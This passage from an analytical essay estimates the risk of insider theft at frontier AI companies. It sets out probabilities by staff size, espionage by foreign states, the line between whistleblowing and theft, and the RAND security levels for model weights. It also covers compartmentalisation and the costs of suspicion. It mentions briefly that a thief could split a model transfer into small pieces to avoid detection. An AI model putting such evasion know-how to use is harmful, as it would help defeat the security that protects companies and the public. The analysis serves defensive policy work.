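Among 3,000 staff, the chance of at least one theft is about 26% if the rate is one in 10,000 and about 95% if it is one in 1,000. The middle estimate for thefts worth suing over is 12 per 10,000, slightly above the higher rate.

The largest AI companies now have well over 3,000 staff. Anthropic had about 5,300 on 30 September 2026, up from roughly 940 at the end of 2024, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026). OpenAI had about 4,500 in March 2026 and planned to reach about 8,000 by the end of the year, according to a Financial Times report summarised by Tetley (2026). Neither company seems to publish how many people can access its most sensitive material, so the first row of the table uses an invented figure of 200.

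| Staff | One in 10,000 steals | One in 1,000 steals | Four in a million steal for a foreign state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 (most sensitive access, invented) | 2% | 18% | 0.08% |
| 3,000 | 26% | 95% | 1.2% |
| 4,500 (OpenAI, March 2026) | 36% | 99% | 1.8% |
| 5,300 (Anthropic, September 2026) | 41% | 99.5% | 2.1% |
| 8,000 (OpenAI's plan for the end of 2026) | 55% | over 99.9% | 3.1% |

At these sizes, an ordinary theft is close to certain in any year unless AI staff are much more honest than other technology workers. Even at the low estimate of 2.4 per 10,000, a company of 5,300 has a 72% chance of at least one theft that year. At the middle estimate, it would have about six. The rate describes technology workers, but the head count includes salespeople and lawyers, so if only half the staff do technical work, the middle estimate falls to three. Most of these thefts would probably involve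 someone taking project files to a new job.

Theft for a foreign state looks far less likely, at about 2% a year for the same company, or 19% over ten years. But this estimate uses the average rate for all American technology workers, most of whom know nothing that a foreign government wants. It is least reliable for the 200 people in the first row, because an intelligence service would try to recruit them first.

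### How AI staff differ from the people in the studies

AI staff earn far more than most of the people in the case files. OpenAI's UK arm spent £258 million on an average of 110 staff in 2025, or about £2.3 million each, mostly in salaries and share awards (Ingham, 2026, *Staff at OpenAI's UK arm cost £2.3m each on average in 2025*). Anthropic spent $3.152 billion on personnel in the first half of 2026, or almost $600,000 for each of the 5,300 people it employed three months later. A few very large share awards may account for much of both averages.

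Someone with that income has less reason to sell secrets. The $300,000 that a Saudi official's adviser paid a Twitter employee is about what Anthropic spends on an average employee in three months. Shares also give staff a reason to protect the company's value, at least until they sell them. But high pay does less to stop people from taking files to a new job, because a rival can match the pay and the files may help them impress their new employer. It also won't satisfy someone who steals out of resentment or conviction. High pay therefore probably lowers the rate of theft for cash but has little effect on theft for a new job, which is the most common kind.

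Frequent moves between rivals, however, raise the risk of theft. OpenAI's recruits in 2026 included people from Google and a researcher who had led Meta's Superintelligence Labs, according to *OpenAI 5 Huge Hires From Google, Meta, OpenClaw And ServiceNow In 2026* (Haranas, 2026). Seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI giant Anthropic files to go public*. These moves are lawful, and changing jobs is not evidence of theft, but each move gives the departing employee an opportunity to take files and a use for them.

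The size of the effect depends on what share of thefts leavers commit. If they commit 80%, and AI staff leave twice as often as other technology workers, the theft rate rises by 80%, from 12 to about 22 per 10,000. Reliable figures on how often AI researchers change employers would make this estimate less uncertain.

Foreign governments also have a stronger interest in AI companies than in most employers. Anthropic says in its stock-market filing that it has been "targeted by individuals seeking employment under false identities", as reported by Constantin (2026), in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*. It also warns that state-backed groups and competitors could pressure existing staff. Companies list risks in such filings partly to protect themselves from investor lawsuits, so this warning is weak evidence that staff have been pressured. The statement about false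 applicants is more useful because it claims that something has already happened. CERT's model mostly describes employees who turned to theft after joining, and an applicant who joins in order to steal would show none of the gradual disappointment it describes.

Nobody knows how much state interest raises the rate of theft. If it makes theft for a foreign state ten times as likely as in the general estimate, a company of 5,300 has a 19% chance of at least one such theft a year. If it makes it 100 times as likely, the chance is 88%. The lack of proven cases is only weak evidence that the rate is low. If frontier AI companies had accumulated 50,000 staff-years without a known case, the underlying rate of known cases could still be as high as 74 per million staff a year, hundreds of times the rate at which prosecutors charge technology workers in general with economic espionage.

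Beliefs about AI could raise or lower the rate of theft. A researcher who thinks advanced AI is dangerous has a reason not to spread it, though she may also want the public to know what her employer is doing. One who thinks everyone should have access to powerful models may be tempted to publish the weights. Some American spies took no money because they believed in a cause. But there seems to be no public case of an employee of a frontier AI company releasing weights on principle. The federal crime of trade-secret theft might not cover such a release.

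### Whistleblowing and leaks to the press

Suppose an engineer copies a document showing that her employer skipped a security test. If she gives it in confidence to a government official solely to report a suspected violation of law, she has immunity under trade-secret law. If she gives it to a journalist, that immunity doesn't apply and she may have broken her contract, but she hasn't given anyone technology they can use. If she also gives a competitor the company's training code, she has committed theft, even if her complaint about the test is true.

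Insiders are often the first to notice poor security. AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026) cites five people familiar with OpenAI's practices. They said that staff had raised concerns with senior leaders and the board, in some cases before ChatGPT's launch in late 2022, and that some came away thinking management cared more about keeping up with competitors than about security. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company invests heavily in security.

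These people may have disclosed information they had promised to keep confidential, but nothing in the article suggests they took code or designs. Counting them as thieves would inflate the theft rate. If a company used its theft-detection tools to look for these people, it could also discourage staff from reporting the weaknesses that thieves exploit.

### Weights, code and remembered ideas

Whoever steals a model's weights can run the model immediately, without repeating the research that produced it. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Nevo, Karpur and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, identified 38 ways of attacking weights and estimated which kinds of attacker could use each, from opportunistic criminals to the best-resourced states. They then defined five security levels and proposed measures for each, according to a summary with the same title by Irregular,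 a security company whose chief executive was a co-author of the report.

The RAND report's immediate recommendations include setting up programmes against insider threats, having outside teams imitate attackers to test security, and authorising fewer people to access weights. At a rate of one theft per 1,000 people a year, a company that lets 1,000 people copy its weights has a 63% annual chance that at least one of them steals something. Cutting the number of people with access to 50 reduces the chance to 5%, provided the 50 are no more tempted than the rest.

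Access to research ideas is much harder to restrict than access to model weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's work to the techniques and know-how that make AI systems better. It draws on the views of 20 experts and identifies 44 ways in which such ideas can leak. Companies can keep weights on a few secure servers, but ideas exist in code, documents, chat messages and people's heads. Some of the most valuable ideas are also very short. The experts thought the attention mechanism behind the transformer, the design used in most large language models, could have leaked through a conversation at a party.

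The table compares what an employee could take.

| What | Trace | Whether it may leave with the person |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Normally a record of access and a very large transfer | No |
| Code and research documents | A record of any download, but often none of a photographed screen | No |
| A specific secret idea, remembered | Usually none | Not lawfully in principle, but hard to separate from skill |
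| General skill and experience | None | Yes |

A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte. That is more than 20 times the 44 gigabytes that a thief in one of CERT's cases hid on his laptop. A company that monitors transfers should easily notice one this large, although a skilled thief could send the model in small pieces.

Code is easier to take because engineers open it every day. Five people told AsiaOne that anyone with access to OpenAI's code could see the details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work, because most of the code was in one shared repository. The repository's size and complexity may have deterred some thieves, but AI agents can now search it. OpenAI answered that much of its most sensitive work is in separate repositories with strict controls, and that the shared one does not contain model weights.

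A remembered idea is the hardest of the three to protect. The company may own the specific training method a researcher helped invent, but after she joins a competitor there may be no evidence that she took it, unless she wrote it down or told someone where it came from.

A stolen idea can be worth more than stolen weights, depending on who receives it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that a new training method can improve every later model, while weights give the thief only one model. But the recipient needs chips, data and capable engineers to use the method. The method also loses value as competitors improve on it or discover it independently. From 2012 to 2023, improved methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months.

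### Three companies or thirty

Suppose 15,000 researchers work on frontier AI and one in 1,000 steals technology each year. There would be about 15 thefts a year, whether the researchers work for three companies or thirty. If there are three companies with 5,000 researchers each, each company should expect five thefts a year. If there are thirty with 500 each, each company should expect one theft every two years and has a 39% chance of at least one in a given year.

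The loss from each theft can change much more. If each company holds an equal share of the field's secrets, and a thief can reach everything their own company holds, a theft exposes a third of the secrets when there are three companies and a thirtieth when there are thirty. The average theft is therefore ten times as damaging when there are three companies.

This assumes that no two companies know the same secrets, which is unrealistic when they are working on similar problems. If every company instead knows the same half of the field's secrets, and they divide the other half equally, a theft exposes 67% of the total with three companies and 52% with thirty. Concentration then makes a theft only 1.3 times as damaging. A foreign state that wanted the common half could also target the company with the weakest security, and it would have more companies to choose from if there were thirty.

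A large company can limit the damage from a theft by compartmentalisation, letting staff see only the projects they need. In the simple version of the example, if each of the three companies split its researchers into ten groups with no access to one another's work, a theft would again expose only a thirtieth of the field's secrets. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues make compartmentalisation the central principle of their recommendations.

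### What companies say they do about insiders

OpenAI hired Aristedes Mahairas, who had spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, as head of corporate security in August 2025. Constantin, summarising a Financial Times report, says the company has also recruited from the CIA, put turnstiles and "tented spaces" in its offices and separated public meeting rooms from private ones. In August 2026 an executive reassigned a quarter of OpenAI's production engineers to improve its security infrastructure, according to one of AsiaOne's sources.

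Anthropic has hired people from the US intelligence community to watch for risks among its staff. It told the Financial Times that it uses strict vetting, access controls and insider-risk monitoring. Meta's Superintelligence Lab has a building that other employees cannot enter, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit.

Some companies train their staff as well. The Korea Daily's *Silicon Valley* (2026), which draws on the Wall Street Journal, reports that OpenAI's security briefings include cases in which Russian intelligence tried to use sex to entrap American diplomats. Workers at leading AI companies must use privacy screens on public transport and wipe their whiteboards so that cleaners can't read them.

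Most of these measures are better at stopping people from reaching other teams' work than at stopping them from taking their own. Turnstiles, for example, would not have hindered most of the insiders CERT calls "entitled independents", because they stole work from their own projects.

Anthropic also requires more than one employee to authorise access to core datasets, according to The Korea Daily. Such a rule does constrain people with legitimate access. Suppose 200 people have access and each has a one in 1,000 chance of stealing in a given year. Without the rule, the chance of at least one theft that year is 18%. With a two-person rule, a thief needs a willing partner. The 200 people form 19,900 possible pairs, and if each person's honesty is independent of everyone else's, the chance that at least one pair consists of two thieves is about 2%. The real benefit is smaller, because thieves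 recruit friends and trick honest colleagues into approving requests.

It is less clear whether companies plan for sophisticated insiders. *Closing the AI Security Gap* places frontier AI companies at about level 3 on RAND's scale, a level that should disrupt criminal groups and insiders but not states. This rating is one commentator's judgement, and outsiders can't easily check it. If it is right, companies may be least prepared for an employee who works for a foreign intelligence service, because such a person has both an insider's access and a state's resources.

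Anthropic made a similar distinction in the May 2025 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards its models require. Anthropic's third security level covered basic insider risk but excluded sophisticated insiders and insiders working for a state. The policy defined sophisticated insiders as people who had, or could request, access to systems that process model weights, so the exclusion applied to the people best placed to copy a model. OpenAI described a broader scope in November 2026, telling AsiaOne that its programme protects against insiders, cybercriminals and nation-states, without saying how capable an insider the programme could stop.

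### Why the risk may be greater than the estimates

The rates come mostly from thefts that ended in lawsuits, so they probably miss people who use what they remember. A company preparing to go public also has a strong reason to settle a theft quietly. Head counts leave out insiders who are not employees. In April 2026, for example, an unauthorised group reportedly used Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model in limited release, through access that Anthropic had given to a contractor. Nothing in that account indicates that the group copied the weights.

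Rapid hiring adds to the uncertainty. At least 82% of Anthropic's staff in September 2026 had joined since the end of 2024, even if everyone who worked there then had stayed. Managers have had little time to get to know these newer employees, many of whom presumably arrived with knowledge of a competitor's work.

AI tools can also make an insider's search easier. Prosecutors say that Abdulrahman Alfozan, the engineer accused of bugging OpenAI, used an internal AI tool to find documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia, and that he looked for the officials most likely to meet Saudi ministers. If so, he could find in minutes information that an earlier thief might have had to ask several colleagues for. The tool may also have recorded his questions.

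Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted twenty experts, who rated human intelligence threats, such as recruiting an employee, as highly feasible for every type of attacker. Weaker attackers apparently do not need great technical skill to try this, but the experts' judgements do not measure how often it happens.

### Why it may be smaller, and what suspicion costs

The figure of six thefts a year is probably less alarming than it sounds. It depends on a guess about how many thefts go undetected, and many of the stolen files would have little value to anyone else. A thief can also fail to use valuable files, as Linwei Ding did with those he took from Google.

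Some of the most prominent warnings come from people with a personal stake in the subject. The chief executive of Strider, which sells intelligence about state-backed threats, says that spies target big technology companies "in the same way" as they target countries. He may be right, but he would benefit if companies believed him. Former employees who criticise a company's security may have both good information and old grievances.

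Protection can also slow research. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think companies can reach level 3 protection for research ideas with fairly familiar measures, including data classification and an insider-threat programme. Levels 4 and 5 would require isolated buildings, government-standard vetting and limits on researchers' travel and communication. Will DePue, who resigned from OpenAI in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security".

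A rough calculation shows why companies might hesitate to impose restrictions. Historically, better methods have cut the computing power needed for a given result by a factor of about three each year. If that pace continued and restrictions slowed a company's research by a tenth, its improvement would be 3^0.9, or about 2.7-fold. After a year, it would need about 12% more computing power than an unrestricted company to get the same result. The restrictions would slow its research every year, whether or not anyone tried to steal from it, but they could still be worthwhile if they prevented the loss of a model that had taken years and billions of dollars to build.

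Suspicion also harms the people suspected. Most staff flagged by a screening test will be innocent, so a company that treats every alert as an accusation will lose good researchers and make others reluctant to report their own mistakes. It may also start to avoid applicants from particular countries, which would prevent very little theft. If one country's nationals made up a tenth of a company's 5,300 staff and committed half of its thefts for foreign states, excluding them would remove 530 employees and prevent about one such theft every 94 years. If the company's rate of such thefts were ten times the general rate, it would prevent about one every nine years.
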